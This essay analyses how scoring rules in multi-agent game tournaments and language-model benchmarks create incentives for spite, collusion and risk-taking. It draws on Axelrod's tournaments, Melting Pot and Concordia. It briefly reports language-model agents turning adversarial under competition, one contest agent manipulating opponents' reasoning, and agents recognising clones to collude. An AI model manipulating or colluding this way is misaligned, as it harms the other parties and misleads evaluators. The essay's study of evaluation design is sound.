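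Xu and colleagues also tested a prompting method that asked models to predict each player's choices from several players' points of view. With this method, GPT-4 won 76.2% of its prisoner's dilemma games and averaged 10.6 points, while GPT-3.5-turbo won 52.4% and averaged 11.6. They note that GPT-4 won more but scored lower, and they describe its play as more rational. They measure rationality in this game by the share of rounds in which a model defects, so a higher rationality score unsurprisingly goes with more wins. With only 21 games per model, the one-point difference in average score may well be noise.

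In one pair of their matches, GPT-3.5-turbo first lost with 8 points to an opponent's 13, and then, with the new prompts, won with 15 points to 10 and 5. But the three players' combined score only rose from 29 to 30, far below the 45 that steady cooperation would have earned. Although these models are long out of date, later contests have kept the same definition of winning.

*MINDGAMES* (Wang, Thöni, Kempinski and colleagues, 2026) reports on a competition at the 2025 NeurIPS machine-learning conference that drew 944 agents from 76 teams. One of its four games was a three-player prisoner's dilemma. Players exchanged messages before each round and then chose separately whether to cooperate with each of the other two. At the end, the player or players with the highest total received +1 and the others −1, and the organisers used TrueSkill to turn these results into ratings. Three agents that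 cooperated throughout would tie and receive +1 each, as would three that defected throughout.

Wang and colleagues consider the prisoner's dilemma one of their most interpretable games because no match ended in a forfeit. That is partly because the software replaced invalid moves with cooperation. The lack of forfeits makes it clearer who won, but an agent's rating still doesn't show how much its group earned. Wang and colleagues also compare TrueSkill with each agent's total reward, which they say preserves the margin of victory. In this game, though, the total is only a sum of +1s and −1s, so it also leaves out the margin in game points.

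Wins can also come from other agents' mistakes. In Secret Mafia, a hidden-role game in the same competition, the top-ranked agent among the smaller models made an error in 4 of its 130 games, while an opponent made one in 129. In 61 games, an opponent's error led to a forfeit. Wang and colleagues conclude that the ranking mostly reflected how well agents survived games in which their opponents made errors, rather than strategic skill. They recommend reading a leaderboard this way when more than about 30% of games contain errors and the typical failed game ends before half its expected length.

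He et al. include a two-player, five-round prisoner's dilemma among their competitive games. The player with the higher score wins, and a tie counts as half a win. They leave four other games out of the ratings because those games test cooperation or coordination. They report a separate win rate for each of the four, in which a tie does not count as a win.

In one of the four, the stag hunt, two of the ten models have a win rate of 0.0%. In the usual version of this game, everyone does best if all players hunt a stag together, but anyone can take a smaller, safer reward by hunting a hare alone. A player who always hunts the stag either ties with everyone or scores less than those who chose the hare. A model could therefore get 0.0% by cooperating every time, or by playing badly. The public goods game has the same ambiguity, because a player who contributes everything can never finish ahead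 of anyone. He and colleagues note that these figures describe relative results, not how often a group succeeds.

In their bargaining game, a good deal can count as a loss. Accepting less than half of the tokens usually leaves a player with more tokens than rejecting the offer would, but further behind its opponent. GPT-5-mini accepted 81% of such offers, while GPT-4o rejected 78% of them, giving up tokens of its own but denying its opponent a larger gain.

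### The case for counting wins

One advantage of win rates is that an organiser can combine games without finding a common unit. A game with payoffs ten times as large as another's doesn't count ten times as much, because a win counts the same in both. This let He and colleagues rate models across 18 games as different as rock-paper-scissors and Werewolves without rescaling anything.

The organiser still has to decide how much each game counts. If wins are pooled, a game's weight depends on how many matches of it are played. The six hidden-role games supplied 43% of the matches in He and colleagues' competitive games, and a rating based on those six alone put 42 of the 45 pairs of models in the same order as the full rating. The ranking from the two economic games had almost no correlation with the full one (0.04). Even so, giving the five families of games equal weight produced nearly the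 same overall ranking. An organiser should check whether the weighting changes the ranking, and whether a "win" means the same thing in every game, which it did not in *MAgÏC*.

Counting wins also limits the effect of extreme scores. AllD's 1,000 points against AllC dominate its total but count as only one win. In Axelrod's first tournament, removing the two kingmakers dropped TFT from first to eighth on points, but the same four programs stayed at the top by wins: Joss with 10, the entries by Tideman and Chieruzzi and by Stein and Rapoport with nine each, and Feld with eight.

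Counting wins makes very small differences matter more. Joss's program beat Tideman and Chieruzzi's by 214 points to 213, averaged over Axelrod's five runs. Since each extra defection is worth 5 points, Joss's program defected just once more than its opponent in 1,000 rounds. If they had defected equally often, the two would have tied for first place with 11 wins each. An organiser can reduce this problem by treating a match as a draw unless the margin is larger than chance would explain.

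Win rates are also less sensitive to the exact payoffs. Lowering T from 5 to 4.9 moved AllD from first to third on points among the four strategies, but it changed none of the match results. As long as T is greater than S and the players make the same moves, the same player wins. This helps if the payoffs are arbitrary, but it also means the organiser could change the reward for mutual cooperation to any number without affecting the results, which is odd for a test of cooperation.

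The strongest argument for counting head-to-head wins is that some real contests depend on relative standing. Only one candidate wins an election, and a company bidding for a contract gains nothing from coming a close second. Rapoport and colleagues point out that nobody ranks chess players by how many pieces they capture. They also suspect that most of the programs in Axelrod's tournament were built to win individual matches, even though the rules told contestants to maximise points.

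In chess, though, capturing pieces is only a means of winning, whereas the points in a prisoner's dilemma are supposed to represent what the players want. Sheriff of Nottingham, a bluffing game in He and colleagues' benchmark, is closer to chess because its own rules rank players by their gold. A sheriff earned 3.96 gold on average by accepting a bribe and 3.16 by inspecting the merchant's bag, but a merchant who got smuggled goods through gained about 5 gold relative to the sheriff. The smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B, inspected 84% of the bags that came with a bribe and ranked first. The win rate was a suitable measure because the aim was to finish with more gold than the other players.

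If relative standing is what matters in a two-player prisoner's dilemma, the payoff should be the margin between the players' scores, which is 0 when both make the same move, +5 for defecting alone and −5 for cooperating alone. Scoring by margin turns a mixed-motive game into one of pure conflict, because one player's gain is always the other's loss, and a player who always defects never falls behind. Counting wins also removes the common interest. With three or more players, some common interest remains, because two can still help each other get ahead of a third.

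## What each scoring rule rewards contestants for doing

Counting wins removes the common interest from a two-player prisoner's dilemma. When contestants are ranked by total points, one can rise by scoring more or by making the others score less, because its rank depends on their totals as well as its own.

This can happen even with the four simple strategies. Suppose AllC, TFT and Grim have already entered, and a fourth contestant is choosing between AllD and a second copy of TFT. If it enters TFT, everyone cooperates in every match and all four programs tie on 1,800 points, leaving out self-matches. If it enters AllD, it earns only 1,408, but TFT and Grim drop to 1,399 each and AllC to 1,200. A contestant rewarded for each point should therefore enter TFT, while one that wants to finish first should enter AllD, giving up 392 points to turn a four-way tie into an outright win.

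That is spite: the contestant lowers other agents' payoffs while its own payoff stays the same or falls. It works here only because there are so few contestants. With one more copy of TFT among the opponents, AllD would earn 1,612 points and finish well behind TFT and Grim, which would earn 1,999 each.

### Prizes that depend on rank

In the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Competitions Without Spiteful Incentives*, Caspar Oesterheld writes that the most principled scheme would pay contestants in proportion to their points, so that 100 points earn $100. He considers this impractical because it would pay people just for entering, and an entry fee to prevent that might bring the tournament under gambling law. Organisers also can't control which contestants get attention. Axelrod offered no prize money, but his book made tit for tat famous. Most tournaments therefore end up with a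 ranking prize, a reward in money or prestige that depends on final position.

To show what a ranking prize encourages, Oesterheld modifies the repeated prisoner's dilemma so that a player occasionally gets the chance to deduct 100 points from its opponent. The player's own score doesn't change, and the opponent can't detect the deduction and so can't retaliate. A contestant paid by the point has no reason to do this, but one competing for a ranking prize would always do it, because the loss might drop the opponent below it in the standings. It would even give up a few of its own points for the opportunity.

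If every contestant reasons this way, they all lose points but their ranking doesn't change. Suppose AllD, TFT, Grim and AllC each get this chance once per match and always take it. Each program loses 300 points, which leaves AllD on 1,108, TFT and Grim on 1,099 and AllC on 900. But none of them can safely abstain. If TFT alone held back, it would still have 1,099 points, while Grim would have 1,199 and move ahead of it.

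### What an opponent's point is worth

Oesterheld doesn't quantify the incentive. The following calculation is not his, and it assumes that a contestant in a field of N entrants cares about its own total minus the average of the other entrants' totals. Sorting agents by this difference gives the same order as sorting them by points, so the difference is a reasonable stand-in for rank when a contestant can't tell which rivals will finish close to it.

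A contestant's relative standing is its own score minus the average of the other N − 1 entrants' scores, so it falls by 1/(N − 1) when an opponent gains a point and rises by the same amount when an opponent loses one. With 40 entrants, making an opponent lose 100 points raises the contestant's standing by 100/39, or about 2.56 points. The contestant should therefore be willing to give up anything less than that from its own score to do it.

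The same weight changes how easily cooperation can survive. Write k for 1/(N − 1), and subtract k times the opponent's payoff from the player's own in each round:

- Mutual cooperation is worth 3 − 3k.
- Defecting against a cooperator is still worth 5, because the opponent gets 0.
- Mutual defection is worth 1 − k.

Axelrod's condition for cooperating with Grim was that w, the worth of the next round relative to the present one, must be at least (T − R)/(T − P). If a match can end after any round, w is the probability that it continues. Putting in the new values gives:

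w ≥ (2 + 3k)/(4 + k) = (2N + 1)/(4N − 3)

| Entrants | Worth of an opponent's point | Most a contestant would pay to inflict a loss of 100 | Lowest w at which Grim sustains cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any number, no relative concern | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 40 | −0.026 | 2.56 | 0.52 |
| 15 | −0.071 | 7.14 | 0.54 |
| 4 | −0.333 | 33.33 | 0.69 |
| 2 | −1 | 100 | 1 |

With two entrants, the threshold is 1, which w cannot reach if the match might end. The game is then one of pure conflict, as it is when an organiser counts wins. The threshold falls quickly with more entrants. With three, it is 0.78, well below the w of about 0.997 in Axelrod's second tournament.

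Oesterheld guesses that the problem is relatively insignificant in simple prisoner's dilemmas because a player can't hurt an opponent without losing much as well. The payoffs support this guess. If a player ends mutual cooperation for good, both players drop from 3 points a round to 1 once the opponent retaliates. The player therefore loses one point for each point the opponent loses, and with 40 entrants, each point the opponent loses is worth only 1/39 of a point to the player. AllC is an exception because it never retaliates. By defecting against AllC instead of cooperating, AllD gains 400 points and AllC loses 600. This is why entering AllD was worthwhile in the four-strategy field even though it did badly against TFT and Grim.

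Oesterheld expects that more complex games may well have ways for an agent to harm an opponent while losing little itself. An organiser can look for them by checking how many points an agent can make its opponent lose for each point it gives up. If the ratio is higher than N − 1, a contestant who cares about relative standing will find the harm worthwhile.

### When only first place counts

When only first place wins a prize, a contestant can decide the tournament by lowering the score of the only other likely winner, however many others have entered. It gains nothing by doing the same to an opponent that was going to finish 30th. In Axelrod's second tournament, TFT beat Danny Champion's entry by 0.85 points a match, or about 54 points over 63 matches. Champion's program would have finished first if it could have lowered TFT's score by 100 points in the match between them. Measured by relative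 standing, the same loss would have improved the program's result by only 1.6 points.

Oesterheld notes that sometimes only two entrants have a realistic chance of winning, perhaps because the task is technically difficult. If those two can recognise each other, their match is effectively zero-sum. The same may be true of benchmarks with a few strong models and many weak ones.

A first-place prize can also discourage harm, because weakening the leader helps all of its rivals. In the four-strategy field, AllD leads TFT and Grim by 9 points. If TFT gives up 1 point to take 100 from AllD, AllD falls to 1,308 and TFT to 1,398, so Grim wins with its unchanged 1,399.

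### Spite in small populations and in workplaces

Biologists reached a similar result. Schaffer (1988), in *Evolutionarily stable strategies for a finite population and a variable contest size*, asked which behaviour can persist in a finite population without a different behaviour spreading. He found that such behaviour is "spiteful", meaning that a player acts to lower its competitors' payoffs as well as to raise its own, and more so in smaller populations. Evolution in a small population works like a ranking prize because, as Konrad and Morath (2011) explain in *Evolutionarily Stable In-group Favoritism and Out-group Spite in Intergroup Conflict*, an individual in a finite population can improve its relative standing either by earning more or by reducing what others earn.

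The link to the thresholds above is exact. Neill (2004), in *Evolutionary stability for large populations*, writes out Schaffer's payoffs for a population of N players, each of whom plays all the others. With one AllD and N − 1 copies of Grim, Grim earns the higher average payoff under these formulas when w is above (2N + 1)/(4N − 3). The lone AllD has an advantage because every copy of Grim must play against an AllD and it never does. Leaving out self-matches helped AllD in the four-strategy round-robin for the same reason.

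Gu, Hehenkamp and Leininger (2018), in *Evolutionary Equilibrium in Contests with Stochastic Participation*, apply this idea to contests in which players spend effort on a chance to win a single prize. They note that Schaffer's concept is equivalent to maximising relative payoff. With n potential contestants, the evolutionarily stable effort is n/(n − 1) times what players would choose if each cared only about its own payoff. That is twice the effort with two potential contestants and about 2.6% more with 40.

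Economists have studied the same incentives among employees who compete for promotions and bonuses. *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts* (Lazear and Rosen, 1981) showed that paying risk-neutral workers by rank can be as efficient as paying them by output. That result covers how much workers produce themselves, but not what they might do to one another. *Pay Equality and Industrial Politics* (Lazear, 1989) argued that when workers are rewarded relative to one another, smaller differences in pay reduce uncooperative behaviour that harms the firm.

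Some experiments support this. *Sabotage in Tournaments* found that in repeated laboratory tournaments, a larger gap between the prizes increased both effort and sabotage. Participants sabotaged less when the instructions called it "sabotage". *The Hunger Game Debate* (2025) reports that language-model agents also develop harmful adversarial behaviour under competitive pressure in debates.

For a benchmark, Lazear's advice would mean reducing the difference in reward between first and second place. An organiser might, for example, share the prize equally among the top ten. This would remove the fight for first place, but contestants near the cut-off would still have a reason to harm each other.

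### Splitting the field into two groups

Oesterheld proposes a way to remove the incentive altogether:

1. Divide the entrants into Group A and Group B, for instance at random.
2. Have every agent in Group A play every agent in Group B, with no matches inside a group.
3. Add up each agent's points as usual.
4. Rank the agents in Group A only against one another, and do the same in Group B.

An agent never plays the rivals it is ranked against, so nothing it does in a match changes their totals. It can improve its rank only by earning more points itself. (This assumes that agents don't carry memories between matches. Otherwise, an agent in Group A could provoke an opponent in Group B into treating its rivals badly.)

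If the contestant choosing between AllD and TFT shares a group with Grim and faces AllC and TFT, it earns 1,204 points with AllD and 1,200 with TFT, while Grim earns 1,200 either way. If it shares a group with AllC and faces TFT and Grim, it earns 408 with AllD and 1,200 with TFT, while AllC earns 1,200 either way. In both cases, the choice that earns more points ranks at least as high as the other. The design removes spite, but AllD can still win by exploiting AllC.

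Conferences use the same idea in peer review. A researcher who has submitted a paper might give a competing paper a low score to improve their own paper's chances, so organisers can avoid assigning reviewers to papers that compete with their own.

The split makes the results less precise. In a round-robin with 40 entrants, each agent meets 39 opponents. Oesterheld says that the split reduces this to 19, although two groups of 20 would give each agent 20. If the opponents are like random draws from a larger pool, the uncertainty in an agent's average score grows by about 40%. The number of matches also falls, from 780 to 400, which saves money when the agents are expensive to run. Spending the savings on repeat matches wouldn't make up for meeting fewer opponents.

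The organiser also cannot fix this by drawing many random splits and averaging each agent's results, because two agents that met in one split would then compete in the combined ranking, and each would again gain from the other's losses.

A harder problem is that other people may merge the two rankings. If the organiser publishes the programs, anyone can run an ordinary round-robin with them. Even if the organiser publishes only the scores, readers may treat the contestant with the highest score across both groups as the real winner. This comparison is unfair when the groups are small, because the two group winners faced different opponents, but it becomes fairly accurate, and so more tempting, when the groups are large. If contestants expect the merged ranking to bring prestige, they again have an incentive for spite.

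Oesterheld suggests publishing less information about the scores. An organiser could report only how far each agent finished behind the leader of its group. But if both groups contain a copy of AllD, a reader could use the two copies to estimate the original scores. Publishing only the ranking would hide more, but readers could no longer tell whether the second-place agent scored nearly as well as the winner.

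This is a serious drawback for a benchmark, because readers need the full table of pairings to check a result, and the same table lets them merge the rankings. In a large prisoner's dilemma tournament, where contestants gain little from spite, the full table is probably more useful. The split makes more sense when the field is small or when the game lets contestants harm others at little loss to themselves, though losing half the opponents also matters most in a small field.

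### Taking risks to finish first

Awarding prizes by rank also changes how much risk is worth taking. Oesterheld compares two strategies. One reliably earns 90 points and finishes between 10th and 20th. The other has a 10% chance of earning 100 points and coming first, and otherwise earns 0 and comes last. The risky strategy averages only 10 points, but it is the better entry if only the top three places are rewarded.

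When the prize in a forecasting competition depends on rank, forecasters often do better by reporting something other than their honest estimate, because they want their score to vary more. A forecaster who expects to lead might instead want it to vary less.

A contestant can also gamble on who else will enter. Suppose TFT and Grim are certain to enter and AllC might. A contestant who enters another TFT ties for first either way, with 1,800 points if AllC enters and 1,200 if it doesn't. A contestant who enters AllD wins outright with 1,408 points if AllC enters, but comes last with 408 if it doesn't. AllD earns fewer points in both cases, but if tied winners share the prize equally, it has the higher expected prize whenever the chance that AllC enters is above 4/13, or about 31%.

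Dividing contestants into groups doesn't remove this problem, since they still want a high rank within their group. Publishing only the ranking, without scores, probably makes it worse, because a close second place then earns less recognition. An organiser can reduce the temptation by rewarding more places, or by scoring each agent across many plausible mixes of other agents.

### Programs that feed a leader

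So far in this section, each contestant has had one entry. In 2004, the organisers of a twentieth-anniversary rerun of Axelrod's tournament allowed several entries each, and a team from Southampton won with programs designed to help one another. The University of Southampton (2004) described the winning solution as one that let agents "collude, rather than compete with each other".

Rogers, Dash and colleagues (2007), the winning team, describe how their programs worked together in *Coordinating team players within a noisy Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma tournament*. The programs could communicate only through their moves, so each began a match with a fixed sequence of cooperations and defections that served as a password. One program was the leader and the rest were members. When a member recognised the leader, it cooperated for the rest of the match while the leader defected, giving the leader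 5 points a round. Members that recognised each other cooperated, but they always defected against outsiders, which held down the scores of the leader's rivals. The leader played outsiders roughly as tit-for-tat would.

Noise in the tournament could garble a password, so the team used error-correcting codes, which add redundant moves that let a program read the password even when a few moves go wrong. The team calculated that if 10% of moves go wrong, two of its programs have a 53% chance of recognising each other with a plain three-move password and an 89% chance with a 15-move code that can correct three errors.

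A few colluders can be enough to win. Rogers and colleagues ran their team against 18 other programs, again with a 10% error rate. A team of two won 48% of the tournaments, a team of three won 86% and a team of five won 96%. TFT on its own had finished sixth among those 18 programs.

In 2004 the Southampton team entered far more programs than it needed. Grossman (2004), in *New Tack Wins Prisoner's Dilemma*, reported 60, but Rogers and colleagues describe four teams of 28, or 112 of the 223 entries. A rival team also counted 112. Southampton took the top three places, and many of its other programs finished at the bottom. Its programs that always defected against outsiders earned few points but rarely lost those matches. This probably contributed to the negative correlation between wins and points that Rapoport and colleagues found in the 2004 results.

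Slany and Kienreich's rival team had tried the same thing. They submitted more than 10,000 clones to support a leader of their own, but the organisers admitted only one. In *On some winning strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, they report that in the league without noise, Southampton's best program earned 117,057 points and the best program from outside Southampton's team, a copy of Grim, earned 100,611. They estimate that another 100 supporters would have put their own leader 43% ahead of Southampton's. With that many supporters, a leader's score mostly measures how many programs its team was allowed to enter.

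The ranking prize makes feeding a leader worthwhile. When a member lets the leader exploit it, the pair earns 5 points a round, compared with 6 if both cooperate. A team rewarded for the total points of all its programs would have them cooperate with one another. Under a ranking prize, the team is willing to give up the extra point because only its best program matters. The prize doesn't have to be large. The winners received a small plaque and an unexpected $50, but as the organiser Graham Kendall told Grossman, everyone in the field knew who had won Axelrod's competition.

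### Whether the split stops collusion

Dividing the field at random doesn't stop a team from colluding if it has programs in both groups. If the 2004 entrants had been split this way, about half of the leader's opponents would still have been Southampton programs. Those programs, in the other group, would have given points to the leader and defected against the rivals in the leader's group. The team could also have appointed a second leader and tried to win both groups.

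Placing all of a team's programs in one group would work better. They would never play each other, so they couldn't give points to the team's leader, and their defections would hurt only programs that the leader isn't ranked against. The organiser would also have to limit how many programs each team could enter, because Southampton's 112 programs in 2004 would have filled an entire group.

To do this, the organiser must know which programs belong together. Slany and Kienreich entered some of their colluding programs under the name of an invented person, Constantin Ionescu, and the organisers apparently didn't notice. They also argue that recognising collusion is undecidable in general, meaning no procedure can give the right answer for every possible set of programs. In a real tournament, the organiser can at least record every move, but the moves may be hard to interpret. In a 2005 league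 that allowed one program per team, Slany and Kienreich noticed that two of the lowest-ranked programs seemed to be helping the winner. They later concluded that this was most likely a coincidence, partly because the same two programs had also seemed to help their own entry.

Limits on team size had mixed results. The 2005 organisers capped entries at 20 per institution, but the 2004 results led many more researchers to submit teams. In the league without noise, leaders from different teams took three of the top four places. Southampton won the noisy league again, by 5%.

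Rogers and colleagues also tested tournaments that repeatedly remove the lowest-scoring program. Under noise, this failed to eliminate team members that sacrifice themselves, because they earned so much by cooperating reliably with one another that they usually ranked just behind the leader. When elimination depended on the total score over all rounds so far, teams of three or more won every time.

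The most practical protection is probably to allow one entry per verified team and check whether any agent gets an unusual share of its points from a few opponents. Recalculating the ranking without those opponents, as with Axelrod's kingmakers, would show how much the agent's rank depends on them.

### The incentives compared

The table shows how much an opponent's point is worth to a contestant with a single entry, if the contestant's own point is worth 1.

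| Rule | What the contestant tries to maximise | Worth of an opponent's point |
|---|---|---|
| Payment per point | Its own total | 0 |
| Ranking by points, where every place counts | Roughly, its total minus the others' average | −1/(N − 1), or −0.026 with 40 entrants and −1 with 2 |
| Ranking by points, with a prize for first place only | Its chance of having the highest total | 0 for an opponent with no chance of winning, and as low as −1 for its only serious rival |
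| Match wins | Its chance of finishing each match ahead | −1 while the match is still undecided |
| Two groups, ranked separately | Its rank among agents it never plays | 0, unless contestants expect someone to merge the rankings |

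## Scoring against partners the organiser chooses

Oesterheld's split removes the incentive for spite because no agent plays the rivals in its own ranking. An organiser can get the same effect with a single ranking by supplying all the opponents. Each focal agent plays the same unranked background partners, and its score is usually the points it earns with them.

When the organiser chooses the partners, contestants can't change one another's scores, so they can't take points from a rival or feed points to a team leader. New entrants also leave existing scores unchanged, so an organiser can compare agents tested a year apart. This design can also require fewer matches. Testing 40 agents with ten partners each takes 400 matches, compared with 780 for a round-robin, and a 41st agent adds ten matches instead of 40.

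Organisers often keep the partners hidden until the test, so that developers can't train their agents against them.

### Melting Pot

*Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) introduced a benchmark of this kind to test reinforcement learning agents in situations that training had not covered, much as researchers test an image classifier on new images. An agent's partners are part of the task it faces, so changing the partners turns one game into many tests. This takes less work than building a new game for every test.

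Melting Pot therefore separates the game, which Leibo and colleagues call the substrate, from the background population that plays it. A substrate and a background population together make a scenario. Developers can train their agents in the substrate for as long as they like, but the agents don't meet the background partners until the test. The 2021 version had 21 substrates, with 2 to 16 players each, and about 85 scenarios. In one substrate, Clean Up, players harvest berries that grow poorly if the river gets too dirty, and each player would rather harvest than clean.

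The background partners are learned agents too. Leibo and colleagues rewarded them for particular behaviours and rejected any that failed to learn the intended behaviour. For Clean Up, they made a partner that cleans only if other players are cleaning.

The main score is the focal per-capita return, the average reward of the focal agents in a scenario, excluding the background partners. *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022) kept this score and gave players different roles, which developers also don't know in advance.

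A scenario is in visitor mode when background partners outnumber focal agents. This can test whether a newcomer picks up the conventions of an existing group. In resident mode, focal agents are the majority, and the scenario tests whether they keep cooperating when a few strangers are present. Leibo and colleagues also ran "universalization" scenarios, in which copies of one agent fill every place, like a self-match with more players.

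The four simple strategies show how much the mode matters. Suppose ten players meet in pairs for 200 rounds. A visitor scenario has one focal agent and nine background partners, and a resident scenario has nine copies of the focal agent and one background partner. These are the focal agents' average points per match:

| Scenario | AllC | AllD | TFT or Grim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visitor among nine AllC | 600 | 1,000 | 600 |
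| Visitor among nine AllD | 0 | 200 | 199 |
| Visitor among nine TFT | 600 | 204 | 600 |
| Residents with one AllC | 600 | 289 | 600 |
| Residents with one AllD | 533 | 200 | 555 |
| Residents with one TFT | 600 | 200 | 600 |

An organiser who used only the three visitor scenarios would rank AllD first, with an average of 468 points against 466 for TFT and Grim. Over the three resident scenarios, AllD has by far the lowest average, 230 against 585, because it mostly plays copies of itself.

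Leibo and colleagues tested three learning algorithms, each in a selfish version and a "prosocial" version that shared rewards among all players during training. The prosocial agents did worse overall, although in Clean Up only they learned to do significantly better than random play. In the stag hunt, two of the prosocial agents scored about as well as their selfish counterparts in training but fell closer to the level of random play in the test. They had trained only with cooperative partners, so defectors could exploit them. Scoring the agents only with their training partners would have hidden this weakness.

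To combine scenarios, Leibo and colleagues rescaled the scores in each one so that the worst agent tested scored 0 and the best scored 1. This brings back some dependence on which other agents are tested, since a new best agent lowers the others' rescaled scores. They also note that the ranking depends on how much each scenario contributes to the total.

### The 2023 contest and a second look at its scores

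In 2023 Melting Pot became a public contest with 23 teams. In the final evaluation, each team could submit up to three entries, which the organisers tested on 51 held-out scenarios. *Beyond the high score* (Tešić, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) examined whether the highest-scoring entries were also the best at cooperating.

The organisers had labelled each scenario with the cooperative abilities it demanded, such as reciprocity, forgiveness or following conventions. Tešić and colleagues started with 16 labels and kept seven, dropping duplicates and any that weren't associated with lower scores. For each entry, their statistical model estimates the chance of success when a scenario makes a particular demand, and a "base chance" of success when the demand is absent. The model multiplies these probabilities, so strength in one ability can't make up for weakness in another.

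Some lower-scoring entries had higher estimates for reciprocity and convention following than some higher-scoring ones. The high scorers all had a higher base chance, meaning they did well where a scenario made few cooperative demands. The contest's winner used hard-coded rules tailored to particular substrates. Tešić and colleagues suspect that several learned entries had also specialised in situations where cooperation brought little advantage.

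This is only moderate evidence about who cooperated well. The model estimates an entry's ability for reciprocity from its scores in scenarios labelled "reciprocity", but doesn't measure whether the entry reciprocated. Some labels apply to only a few scenarios. The model also predicted some entries' scores poorly, and Tešić and colleagues left those entries out of the comparison. Even so, the winner's method shows that hiding the partners doesn't stop developers from writing rules for a game they already know.

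### The Concordia Contest

The Concordia Contest at the 2024 NeurIPS conference hid more of the test. Contestants could practise on five types of game, but the final evaluation changed the time and place of each story, the number of players and the partners. Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025) report in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* that 197 people took part and 25 teams submitted final agents.

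All the agents ran on the same language model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters. Teams wrote only the code around it, which could store memories, do calculations or decide what to ask the model. This prevented richer teams from winning by using a larger model. The results therefore reflect different ways of using one small model from 2024, and are weak evidence of how well current models cooperate.

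Agents said what they wanted to do in ordinary language, and a program called the game master decided what happened. The five types of game were:

- **Pub Coordination**, in which friends with different preferences choose where to meet, and a pub may unexpectedly close.
- **Haggling**, in which fruit merchants negotiate prices.
- **Labor Collective Action**, in which workers decide whether to strike for higher wages or keep earning.
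- **State Formation**, in which two villages negotiate an alliance against raiders.
- **Reality Show**, in which contestants talk and then play small games such as the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt.

The evaluation used 14 held-out scenarios, in both resident and visitor modes.

Smith and colleagues describe the score in two ways. Their general protocol, which they call an ideal, scores a focal agent by the share of agents in the scenario that play cooperatively. But they say in the appendix that the contest's cooperation scores were based on individual returns, which a language model assigned from the outcome of each game. The two measures should often agree, because the organisers designed most scenarios so that an agent could do well only by finding mutual gains. They can differ, especially in the few scenarios where the organisers deliberately included uncooperative partners.

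Smith and colleagues rescaled the scores so that 0 was the theoretical minimum in each scenario and 1 the maximum. The average agent scored 0.426, which doesn't mean that agents cooperated 42.6% of the time. Mean scores varied widely between scenarios, and one was close to 0.9. Scores tended to be 10 to 20 percentage points lower when a scenario called for persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behaviour.

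Only five agents scored clearly higher than a baseline called the "rational" agent. The official ranking put 15 of the 25 entries above that baseline, so it suggests a clearer order than the scores support.

### How Concordia turned scores into wins

Smith and colleagues explain that the official ranking used Elo ratings partly because they are simple and widely used, and partly because each game had randomised settings, which made raw scores hard to compare between agents and scenarios. They write in the appendix that the ratings came from "pairwise win–loss records", but don't explain how the organisers decided who had won. In the first stage, agents played with partners the organisers had chosen, so a win presumably meant scoring higher than another agent in the same scenario.

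Unlike in a head-to-head match, an agent can't win this kind of comparison by making the other agent score less, because the two play in separate matches. Suppose each of the four strategies plays against AllC, AllD, TFT and Grim as background partners. For each partner, the organiser compares every pair of strategies and gives one point to the higher scorer, or half a point to each if they tie.

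| | Comparison points out of 12 | Total game points |
|---|---|---|
| **TFT** | 6.5 | 1,999 |
| **Grim** | 6.5 | 1,999 |
| **AllD** | 6 | 1,608 |
| **AllC** | 5 | 1,800 |

AllD won everything when the four strategies played head to head. It no longer does, because a strategy that ends up in mutual defection with TFT now loses to one that reaches mutual cooperation with TFT. But the comparisons still ignore margins. AllD and TFT tie 2–2, although AllD scores only 1 point more than TFT with AllD as the partner and 400 more with AllC, while TFT scores 396 points more than AllD with each of the other two partners. This seems to have mattered little in the contest itself, since Smith and colleagues found that the Elo order closely matched the order by average score.

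They also recalculated the ranking with three voting rules, which treat each result as a ballot that ranks the agents. The main text says that every method produced the same top three, but the tables in the appendix show that this is true only of the final round. In the first stage, the agent megamind came first or tied for first under all three rules, but two of the rules moved the agent that Elo had ranked seventh into the top three. The eventual winner, cgcal, ranged from second to eighth.

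### When the finalists met

After the first stage, the best agents played one another in a cross-play round. The article gives the number of finalists as five in some places and six in others. The difference is whether the rational baseline is counted, since the tables list it alongside the top five entries by Elo.

| Agent | First-stage Elo (rank of 26) | Final Elo | Final place by all three voting rules |
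|---|---|---|---|
| cgcal | 1,564 (4) | 1,561 | 1 |
| fluffyagent | 1,577 (2) | 1,538 | 2 |
| Loss-aversion agent | 1,562 (5) | 1,533 | 3 |
| super_agent | 1,566 (3) | 1,476 | 5 |
| Rational baseline | 1,477 (16) | 1,459 | 6 |
| megamind | 1,588 (1) | 1,433 | 4 |

The first-stage leader, megamind, came last by Elo in the final, though the voting rules placed it fourth. Some reshuffling is unsurprising, because only 26 Elo points separated the top five entries, which gives the first an expected score of about 54% against the fifth. But megamind fell from 111 points above the baseline to 26 below it. At least part of its early success seems to have depended on the partners the organisers supplied.

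The final tested agents with partners the organisers hadn't designed. It also brought back the incentive for spite, because finalists could again affect their rivals' scores. By the earlier calculation, if six agents care about relative standing, a rival's lost point is worth a fifth of a point to each of the others. Smith and colleagues report no sabotage. However, one team said its agent manipulated opponents' reasoning in what the team called a "zero-sum competitive environment", although the organisers had designed most of the games to reward cooperation.

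In resident mode, most of the players are copies of the focal agent, so an agent can also raise its score by recognising its copies, as Southampton's programs did with their passwords. One team built an agent that detected clones and cooperated with them, and another built one that switched strategies depending on whether it found likely colluders. They finished the first stage only 20th and 23rd by Elo. The approach might work better with a more capable model, and an agent could then do well in resident mode without being able to cooperate with strangers.

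### Scoring the joint outcome

Melting Pot's main score counts only the focal agents' own points, so it has no penalty for exploiting a background partner. An obvious remedy is to give credit for what the partners earn, or for cooperation itself. In the four-strategy round-robin without self-matches, those scores would be:

| | Own points | Partners' points | Combined points | Lower score in each match, added up | Cooperative moves |
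|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **AllC** | 1,200 | 2,200 | 3,400 | 1,200 | 100% |
| **TFT** | 1,399 | 1,404 | 2,803 | 1,399 | 67% |
| **Grim** | 1,399 | 1,404 | 2,803 | 1,399 | 67% |
| **AllD** | 1,408 | 398 | 1,806 | 398 | 0% |

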